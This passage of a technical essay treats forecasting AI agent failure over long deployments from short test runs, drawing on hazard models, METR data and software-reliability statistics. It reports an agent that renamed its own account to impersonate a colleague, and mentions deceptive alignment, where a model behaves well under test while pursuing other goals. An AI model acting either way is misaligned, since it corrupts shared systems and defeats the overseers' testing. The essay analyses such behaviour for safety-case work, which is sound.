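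Two weeks later Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, because it has an extra parameter, but Ord found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

Hamilton was more careful about which curve to believe. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic one for seven models and worse for seven others. The curves nearly coincide around 50% success and separate at the extremes. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, shapes typical of earlier models would give these forecasts:

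| Curve | Success on tasks of 2.7 hours | Success on tasks of 270 hours | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 0.1% | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.8 | 86% | 14% | 5 minutes |

Hamilton also warned that the time a task takes a human and its difficulty are nearly the same thing in METR's data. As in the study by Khanal and colleagues, the longer tasks are different tasks from the shorter ones, and may be harder from the start.

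### What repeated runs add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve across tasks of different lengths cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, no matter how much data is used.

One case needs only a line of calculus. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard λ per human minute, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is

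∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is METR's logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with a slope β of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhao shows that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any METR curve with β up to 1, and any Weibull curve with κ up to 1, which covers all of Hamilton's fits. In one simulation where each task had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a κ of 0.53.

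Rising hazards can produce the same curves. Zhao gives each task a total hazard of Z(t/s)^k up to length t, where Z is the task's frailty, s is a scale and k is the shape within a task. With a suitable spread of frailties, any k of at least β gives the same logistic curve. If β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply.

Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. If a task's total hazard is H, one run succeeds with probability e^(−H), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2H). That is also the chance that a single run survives twice the total hazard. With a constant hazard, a task must be twice as long to contain twice the hazard. If the hazard rises, less extra length is enough; at k = 2, for example, the task needs to be only 1.4 times as long. Averaged over tasks,

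chance that two runs at length t both succeed = chance that one run at length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

The agent with hazards of 0.001 and 0.02 illustrates the rule for k = 1. Two runs of the same 50-step task both succeed 52% of the time, and so does one run of a 100-step task. Squaring the overall 50-step success rate of 66% would give 43%.

Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of individual runs, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The sets overlap, so TH1.1 is not an independent check of TH1.0. Runs launched together might fail for a shared reason, such as broken infrastructure, so the most careful estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches. Zhao estimated 1/k, which is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 for a rising one. For GPT-5, the estimate was 0.30 in TH1.0 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54) and 0.45 in TH1.1 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.82).

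No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs give no evidence that hazards fall within a task. The separate-batch intervals lay entirely below 1 for all five leading models in TH1.0 and for three of the five that Zhao could test in TH1.1. Taken at face value, these results mean that the hazard rises for these models, whereas Hamilton and Ord had concluded from the same source of data that it falls.

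The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the argument that a falling hazard has not been demonstrated. A rising hazard can be inferred only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task that takes a human one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot be used to test this. The method also assumes that frailty has the same distribution among short and long tasks. If long tasks are harder in every minute, the estimate of k will exceed 1 even when each task's own hazard is constant. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 human minutes and then climbs steadily.

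The source of the human times matters too. When Zhao kept only the TH1.1 tasks on which METR had timed people, no leading model's interval lay entirely below 1. That restriction removes most of the longest tasks. According to METR's announcement of the suite (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people. Correlation between runs could also produce the result, and Zhao's test for correlation within a batch would usually miss a small correlation.

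Zhao's estimates essentially measure how often runs of the same task agree. In an example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If runs of the mixed tasks succeed half the time, two runs of the same task both succeed in about 42% of cases, compared with about 36% at the 50% horizon under constant hazards and a curve with a slope of 0.8. The excess pushes k above 1, but it may only mean that some tasks contain a step the agent cannot do, where q is close to 1, so the agent need not be getting worse as it works.

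### One long task or ten short ones

For a forecast, an assessor needs to know whether the risk belongs to the task or changes with the agent's progress. With half the tasks at a hazard of 0.001 and half at 0.02, 66% of runs survive 50 steps. The chance of surviving 500 steps depends on how those steps divide into tasks:

| Work | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| One task of 500 steps | 30% |
| Ten fresh tasks of 50 steps each | 1.5% |

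A single 500-step task is either safe or risky throughout. The agent survives a safe task with probability 0.999^500, or 61%, and almost never survives a risky one. Half of tasks are safe, so its overall chance of surviving is about 30%. Ten fresh tasks will usually include several risky ones, and the agent has to survive them all. Its average chance of surviving each task is 0.66, so its chance of surviving all ten is 0.66^10, or about 2%.

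An assessor who saw only the 50-step results and assumed a constant hazard would forecast a 1.5% chance of survival for both kinds of work, which is far too low for the long task. An assessor who noticed the falling pooled hazard and extended it to 500 steps would forecast 30% for both, which is 20 times too high for the ten fresh tasks. The second mistake is more dangerous for a safety case because it overstates the chance of survival. An agent that has survived 50 steps of a task has a 79% chance of surviving the next 50 steps of the same task, because the task is now more likely to be a safe one, but the chance returns to 66% when a new task begins.

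The number of tasks matters less than how often the risk is redrawn. If an agent works on ten tasks for one customer, and the customer's systems make all ten safe or all ten risky, its chance of getting through all ten is 30%, the same as for one long task. An agent that looks after an inbox probably falls between having one shared risk and having a separate risk for each task, since some risks come from the company's systems and others from individual messages. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task.

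### Keeping different tasks apart

The most direct remedy is to run each task several times. METR runs each task six times, and Zhao's estimate requires only the number of successes. If y of n runs succeed, the estimated chance that two runs both succeed is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so four successes in six give 0.40. Averaging this over tasks and subtracting the square of the overall success rate gives the variance of the success rate between tasks. In the example with two hazards, the variance is 0.52 minus 0.43, or about 0.09, and the standard deviation is 29 percentage points.

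Labelled runs allow a better test than METR's data because they show the step at which each run failed. An assessor can compare early and late hazards within each task and then combine the comparisons, without assuming that short tasks resemble the beginnings of long ones. Runs of the same task can still differ, for instance if the agent chose a fragile plan at step 2 in only some of them. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, where each shorter version is the beginning of the longer one, and planting errors in some runs. The aim is to separate differences between tasks from recovery and from the effect of earlier mistakes.

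Repeating every task is expensive, so an assessor may instead fit a separate transition matrix to each category of task, as SafetyDrift does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found large differences between categories, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. In video understanding, the length of the video barely affected success, so risk per minute of video would be a poor measure.

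The assessor should calculate a risk from each matrix and then average the risks, because averaging the matrices first usually gives the wrong answer. In the example, the average hazard of 0.0105 implies that 0.5% of runs survive a 500-step task, but the true figure is 30%. The risk also depends on the mix of categories in the deployment. If only one task in ten is risky, the chance of surviving ten fresh 50-step tasks is 32% instead of 1.5%.

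Categories capture only the differences that someone thought to record. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and never on others of similar length, and most of these tasks came from the same few fields. An assessor can account for unrecorded differences by fitting a *mixture of chains*, in which each run belongs to one of several unobserved types. Each type has its own transition matrix and its own share of the runs. A run's type stays the same throughout, whereas the hidden state in a hidden Markov model can change from step to step.

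The usual fitting method first uses the current matrices to calculate the probability that each run belongs to each type. It then re-estimates each type's matrix by dividing counts, with each run's counts weighted by its probability of belonging to that type, and repeats both steps until the values settle. For the runs with error rates of 1% and 40%, once the method has found those rates, a 10-step run with no errors has a 0.7% chance of belonging to the error-prone type. The chance is 31% with one error and 97% with two.

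Sorting tasks into a few types may be too crude, since difficulty probably varies continuously. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives each task its own frailty, a hidden number that multiplies the rate at which agents complete it. Two agents' completion times on the same task are independent given its frailty, but when the frailty is unknown, one agent's slow progress is a reason to expect the other to be slow too.

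Mixtures are weak at long forecasts because these depend almost entirely on the safest type. In the example, almost every run that survives 500 steps is on a safe task. If the hazard of the safe tasks were 0.002 instead of 0.001, survival at 50 steps would fall only from 66% to 63%, which could easily go unnoticed in a few hundred test runs, but survival at 500 steps would fall from 30% to 18%. Also, when a mixture is fitted to one run per task, any fall in the hazard is attributed to differences between runs, even if the agent actually becomes safer as it works. Repeated runs of the same task are still needed to test which is true.

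## When short tests justify claims about long deployments

Repeating a task shows how much its runs differ, but every repeat stops where the test stops. An assessor who forecasts a 5,000-step deployment from 50-step runs has to assume something about 4,950 steps that no run has reached. Written as an argument, the forecast has five premises:

1. The states capture everything in a run's past that matters for its future.
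2. The transition probabilities stay the same beyond the tested length.
3. The deployment has the same mix of tasks and conditions as the tests.
4. No new route to permanent failure opens after the tested length.
5. The tests included the rare moves often enough to estimate their probabilities.

If all five hold, a chain fitted to the short runs gives a good estimate of the risk over the whole deployment.

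### The head start of a clean run

Even when all five premises are true, an assessor who uses a single failure rate instead of the chain can get a badly wrong answer. If an agent has q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery, about 94.5% of its ten-step runs survive. Treating a 100-step run as ten such runs in a row gives a survival rate of 0.945^10, or 57%, but the actual rate is only 11%.

In 1,000 ten-step runs, about 263 make an error. By step 10 only 55 of these have failed, and the other 208 end in the error state. Without recovery, all 208 would eventually have failed, but a failure rate doesn't count them. With labels, the estimate includes them. The runs spend about 8,750 steps in the clean state and 1,090 in the error state, so dividing counts gives q = 263/8,750, or 3%, and b = 55/1,090, or 5%. The chain with these values gives the correct forecast of 11%.

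The bias shrinks as the test runs get longer, and it is much smaller for an agent that recovers:

| Length of the test runs | Forecast for 100 steps from a single rate, r = 0 | Same forecast, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 57% | 72% |
| 20 steps | 37% | 68% |
| 50 steps | 18% | 65% |
| True survival at 100 steps | 11% | 64% |

In the long run, starting without an error gives the agent that never recovers about 30 extra steps, and the agent that does recover about three. A forecast that combines short runs counts these extra steps once per run, but an actual long run includes them only once. Using a single failure rate is therefore safe only if the test runs are much longer than a typical error.

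Errors in real runs can take a long time to produce visible symptoms. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. These percentages measure relative run length, not numbers of steps, but a test that stopped halfway through these runs would have missed many of the symptoms.

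### What would support each premise

Tests of memory can support the premise about states, but short runs limit these tests because a ten-step run cannot contain an error that is 30 steps old. The chain's forecast therefore depends on the assumption that old errors behave like new ones. In the first ten steps of the earlier agent with visible and hidden errors, the hidden errors have not yet built up, so a three-state chain fitted to those steps would put r at 0.28 instead of 0.25 and forecast 67% survival at step 100 instead of 64%. The forecast is also too optimistic if every past mistake makes the next one more likely. For a single long task, it is too pessimistic if the states leave out a lasting difference between safe and risky tasks, because the runs that survive are mostly on the safe ones.

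To support the assumption that the probabilities stay constant, an assessor can compare early and late moves within the tested range, or use a system like the one that solved the million-step puzzle, which gave the model a fresh context at every step. The comparison can't detect changes that start after the tested range, such as when the harness first compresses the context at step 300. If q or b rises after that range, or r falls, the forecast is too optimistic. The forecast could also be too pessimistic, for example if the agent spends its first hour writing tests that catch its later mistakes.

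The premise about tasks and conditions requires the test to match the deployment in more than subject matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring how a system will behave in deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the deployment, and results that reflect a general property of the system, not just that it has learned to pass the test. A random sample of tasks from the deployment itself supports the premise best. Developers tend to choose test tasks that are short and easy to check, and these are probably also easier than real ones, which would make the forecast too optimistic.

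Even a large amount of evidence from a different setting may add little confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a milder environment, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new environment, a conservative calculation gives 84% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises this only to 90%, and the gain levels off.

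Claims about rare transitions need a large number of observed steps to support them. If 2,000 runs of 50 steps contain no permanent failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 steps at 95% confidence, which is a 14% risk over 5,000 steps. Leaving an unseen transition out of the chain makes the forecast too optimistic, while adding an imaginary count to every cell of the transition matrix usually makes it too pessimistic. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) avoids both problems by using two estimators in its Markov model of a robot's mission, including a conservative one for catastrophic failures that have not occurred in testing.

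Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

### A failure route that opens after step 200

The remaining premise, that no new route to permanent failure opens later, differs from the others because better estimation cannot help with it. Two agents could behave identically for 200 steps, after which the first stays safe and the second has a 0.1% chance of permanent failure at every step. Over 5,000 steps, the second would have a more than 99% chance of failing permanently.

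Every possible record of 50-step runs is equally likely from either agent, so by Bayes' rule these records don't change the odds between them. An assessor who gave the second agent a 10% chance before testing should still give it 10% after a million such runs, and the estimated risk for the deployment cannot fall below about 10%. Omitting a failure route can only make the forecast too optimistic here.

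Such a route can open in many ways. An access token may expire after a day, a notes file may outgrow the harness's size limit, or a project may reach the stage where the agent can change the live system. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent that had been making coherent progress starts to loop or contradict itself. They detected meltdowns by looking for a sudden rise in the disorder of the tool calls within a five-step window, and found them in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models they tested. They describe meltdowns as particularly common on long tasks.

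One way to look for routes to failure that appear only late in a run is to compare the kinds of failure in shorter and longer runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does this using a language model to label the failures, after comparing its labels with experts' labels on 40 runs. A kind of failure that appears only in the longer runs suggests that even longer runs may fail in other new ways.

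Another way is to begin test runs from late conditions, with a full context, an old notes file and the permissions of a mature project. This only covers triggers that someone has thought of. Engineers in other fields can often go further by testing a part under more stress than it will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this depends on two conditions, that engineers can identify the relevant stress and that the system responds smoothly to it, and that software normally meets neither. Mittal's experiments suggest that context length, which looks like a natural stress for an agent, was not the main cause of decline there.

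### Three ways to spend the same steps

How many of the premises an assessor needs depends on how the deployment divides its steps. Consider three arrangements of 5,000 steps:

- A coding agent handles 100 separate bug reports in 50 steps each, and every run starts from a fresh copy of the files with an empty context.
- An agent works on one large project. The harness clears its context every 50 steps but keeps the files and a page of notes.
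- An agent manages an inbox continuously and remembers everything it has done.

The claim about bug reports needs the weakest assumptions. No run goes beyond the tested length, so it doesn't matter whether the probabilities change at step 300 or a new route opens at step 200. The assessor doesn't need to model the states, because the share of test runs that failed estimates the risk per run. If 10 of 2,000 test runs failed, the estimated probability of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Starting the test runs clean causes no bias, because the deployed runs start clean too.

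For the project, the forecast depends on what the reset removes. The table uses the agents from the start of this section, with resets every ten steps:

| 100 steps of work | Survival, r = 0 | Survival, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs, all starting clean | 57% | 72% |
| One run in which each reset removes an unresolved error half of the time | 35% | 68% |
| One run in which resets remove no errors | 11% | 64% |

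Resets matter far more to the agent that cannot recover by itself. An assessor testing the middle arrangement should start some runs from the files and notes that earlier runs left behind, because starting every run from clean files would give the figure in the first row.

Short tests justify claims about long deployments of the inbox agent only if all five premises hold in full. Its relevant history keeps growing, so by step 5,000 it may be in a condition unlike any that was tested.

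Most agents in use may be closer to the first arrangement. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

### Why full resets are not always full

Resetting an agent between runs does not undo the changes it made to its environment. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Nobody restored the account, so if the next run starts with an empty context in the same company, the directory will still contain a false entry. The first run may count as a harmless failure even though it raised q for every later run.

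To check for such effects, an assessor can compare the failure rate of the first runs in an environment with that of later ones. If the rate climbs, the runs are parts of one long run. Tests that restore the whole environment before each run won't detect the increase and will make the forecast too optimistic.

Shared faults break the independence of the runs in a different way. Suppose there are 100 runs a day and each has a 0.5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 39% of days have at least one failure, and days with more than four are very rare. But the same average rate could come from a faulty update that occurs on one day in 200 and makes all 100 runs fail. Assuming independence then overstates the chance that a day has any failures and greatly understates the number of failures on the worst day. For a safety case about data leaks, the number on the worst day may matter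 more.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when k runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least the k-th power of the average success rate. It proposes the gap between the two as a sign of dependence between runs. Khanal and colleagues cite a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. The gap probably comes mostly from differences between tasks, but a fault in the model provider's service could also produce a gap like this.

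Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that, when test outcomes may depend on one another, seeing no failures should in some scenarios give an assessor less confidence than seeing a few. This can happen, for example, when the test runs largely repeat one another, so that a thousand successes provide little more evidence than one. A few scattered failures would at least show that the outcomes vary.

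### How far a failure-free record reaches

Suppose now that the failure rate really is constant and no failure has occurred in t₀ steps. Littlewood and Strigini asked how long the good record should then be expected to last. If an assessor considers every failure rate λ equally plausible before the test, the probability density after the test is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of another t steps without failure is

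∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ steps without failure, an agent has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀. To be 99% sure that it will survive 5,000 steps, an assessor needs 495,000 failure-free steps, or 9,900 runs of 50 steps. That much testing is practical for many agents. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the same reasoning requires about a billion failure-free hours of testing for a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

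The formula counts only total steps, so it gives the same result for 9,900 short runs as for 99 runs of 5,000 steps. But only the long runs could have revealed a problem that starts at step 200.

Assessors who want to claim more need other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this helps enough. If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that it does so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. That assumption may well be false for a new language model in an old harness.

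*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a later attempt to use prior beliefs without inventing precise ones. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance of future operation without failure across all the priors under consideration. Suppose an assessor commits to just one belief, that there is a 90% chance that the agent cannot fail in a certain way at all. The other 10% could sit on any failure rate. If an agent with that rate would pass the tests with probability u, and the deployment is m times as long as the tests, the chance of no failure is

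(0.9 + 0.1u^(1+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

The conservative answer is the lowest value this can take, which for m = 1 occurs at u = 0.49. A much higher failure rate would probably have shown up in testing, and a much lower one would do little harm in deployment.

| Deployment compared with total failure-free testing | No prior opinion | 90% prior belief, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 50% | 97% |
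| 10 times as long | 9% | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 91% |

At 100 times the tested length, testing has raised the figure in the last column only from the original 90% to 91%. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point more generally, that the claim an assessor can make depends on the strength of the prior belief and on the ratio of past tests to future demands.

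### Checking the forecast on longer runs

An assessor can test part of the extrapolation directly, by forecasting runs that are longer than those used to fit the chain:

1. Before testing starts, pick some runs at random to continue to 200 steps. Choosing runs afterwards because they lasted would favour the safe ones.
2. Fit the chain to the first 50 steps of the other runs.
3. Write down the forecast share of runs that are clean, in error, completed and failed at steps 100, 150 and 200, with intervals.
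4. Compare the forecast with the long runs.
5. If it holds, limit the claim to a stated multiple of the longest length tested.

For the agent with q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the chain predicts that 40% of runs will survive 200 steps, or 81 of 200 runs. If r halves after step 100, only about 61 will survive. If r stayed the same, chance would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time.

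For a safer agent, the error labels matter more than the failures. If b is a thousandth as large, almost all 200 runs survive whether or not r halves. But if r halves, about 39 of them will contain an error at step 200 instead of the forecast 21, so the check still detects the change. The check would not detect a change in b, so premise 5 remains a problem for rare failures.

No theorem determines how many times longer than the test runs a claimed deployment can be. Steps 2 to 4 above require the chain to predict runs four times as long as those in its data, so four is a natural choice for the next claim. An assessor could run 200 tests each at 200, 800 and 3,200 steps, a total of 840,000 steps, before making a claim about 5,000-step runs. Success at one stage is evidence for the next, but all three sets of tests would miss a route to failure that first opens at step 4,000.

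Signals within short runs are a poor replacement for long runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's uncertainty predict failure on research tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. The measures were weak predictors until a run was 80% to 90% complete, and then became useful.

No published study appears to have fitted a chain to the early steps of real agent runs and used it to predict longer held-out runs. The held-out test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used simulated runs that were no longer than the training runs. Khanal and colleagues compared short tasks with longer ones, but these were different tasks. The million-step puzzle comes close in one respect, because single-step tests correctly indicated that a very long run was possible, but the puzzle's complete state fits in a few lines.

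Mittal's published results allow a rough version of the check. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, made 15 attempts each at hidden chains of two and four links, and each model followed all 90 links without failure. Under a constant hazard, the 95% confidence limit implies at least 59% success on 16 links. The models succeeded in 7%, 13% and 27% of attempts at that length. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, so at least one premise failed by four times the longest tested length. A current model might pass the same check.

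Mittal also extrapolates to 24% success at 100 steps, although no run in the study had more than 32. The paper bases this on an average step reliability of 0.61, which would give only 2% success over eight steps (0.61^8), but its figure for eight steps is 42%. Presumably it averages separate curves for each combination of model and task. In that case, almost all the success at 100 steps comes from the few combinations with nearly perfect step reliability, which is the hardest to measure from short runs.

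### What a safety case could claim

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper 18 years after it appeared, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They maintain that its basic message still holds, but reject the idea that they had set a universal limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to questions such as whether the test environment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Both concerns apply to agents, whose tests often run in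 simulated companies with a language model as judge.

They also wrote that a new version of the paper would put more emphasis on confidence in a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an existing framework, Assurance 2.0, to express that confidence as a probability. It notes that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and leave decision-makers unsure how likely those claims are to be true.

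An assessor who is 90% confident in each of the five premises can be only 59% confident that all are true if the doubts are independent, and that figure could be as low as 50% otherwise. With this much doubt about the premises, a calculated risk of one in a thousand means little unless the assessor can show that a false premise would make the forecast too pessimistic.

Frontier models raise some doubts that older software did not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) uses methods from established safety engineering to rethink safety cases for advanced AI. It includes a case study on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other goals. Test runs of such a model may be unrepresentative, however long they are. If so, the premise that test conditions match deployment conditions fails because the agent can tell the two apart, and longer held-out tests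 would not reveal the failure.

A defensible claim must therefore state its limits. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the coding agent, a claim might name the model and harness versions and cover only bug reports like those in the tests, with a full reset after each report and a limit of 50 steps per run. The harness can enforce the reset and the step limit, which makes premises 2 and 4 properties of the deployment instead of assumptions about the agent.

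An operator who needs longer runs can raise the cap in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a method for self-driving vehicles, called *confidence bootstrapping*. At each stage, the operator calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". Safe operation then tightens the bound for the next stage. For an agent, the operator would also need to keep some runs going beyond the current cap under close supervision, because no number of runs that stop at 50 steps can justify a cap of 200.
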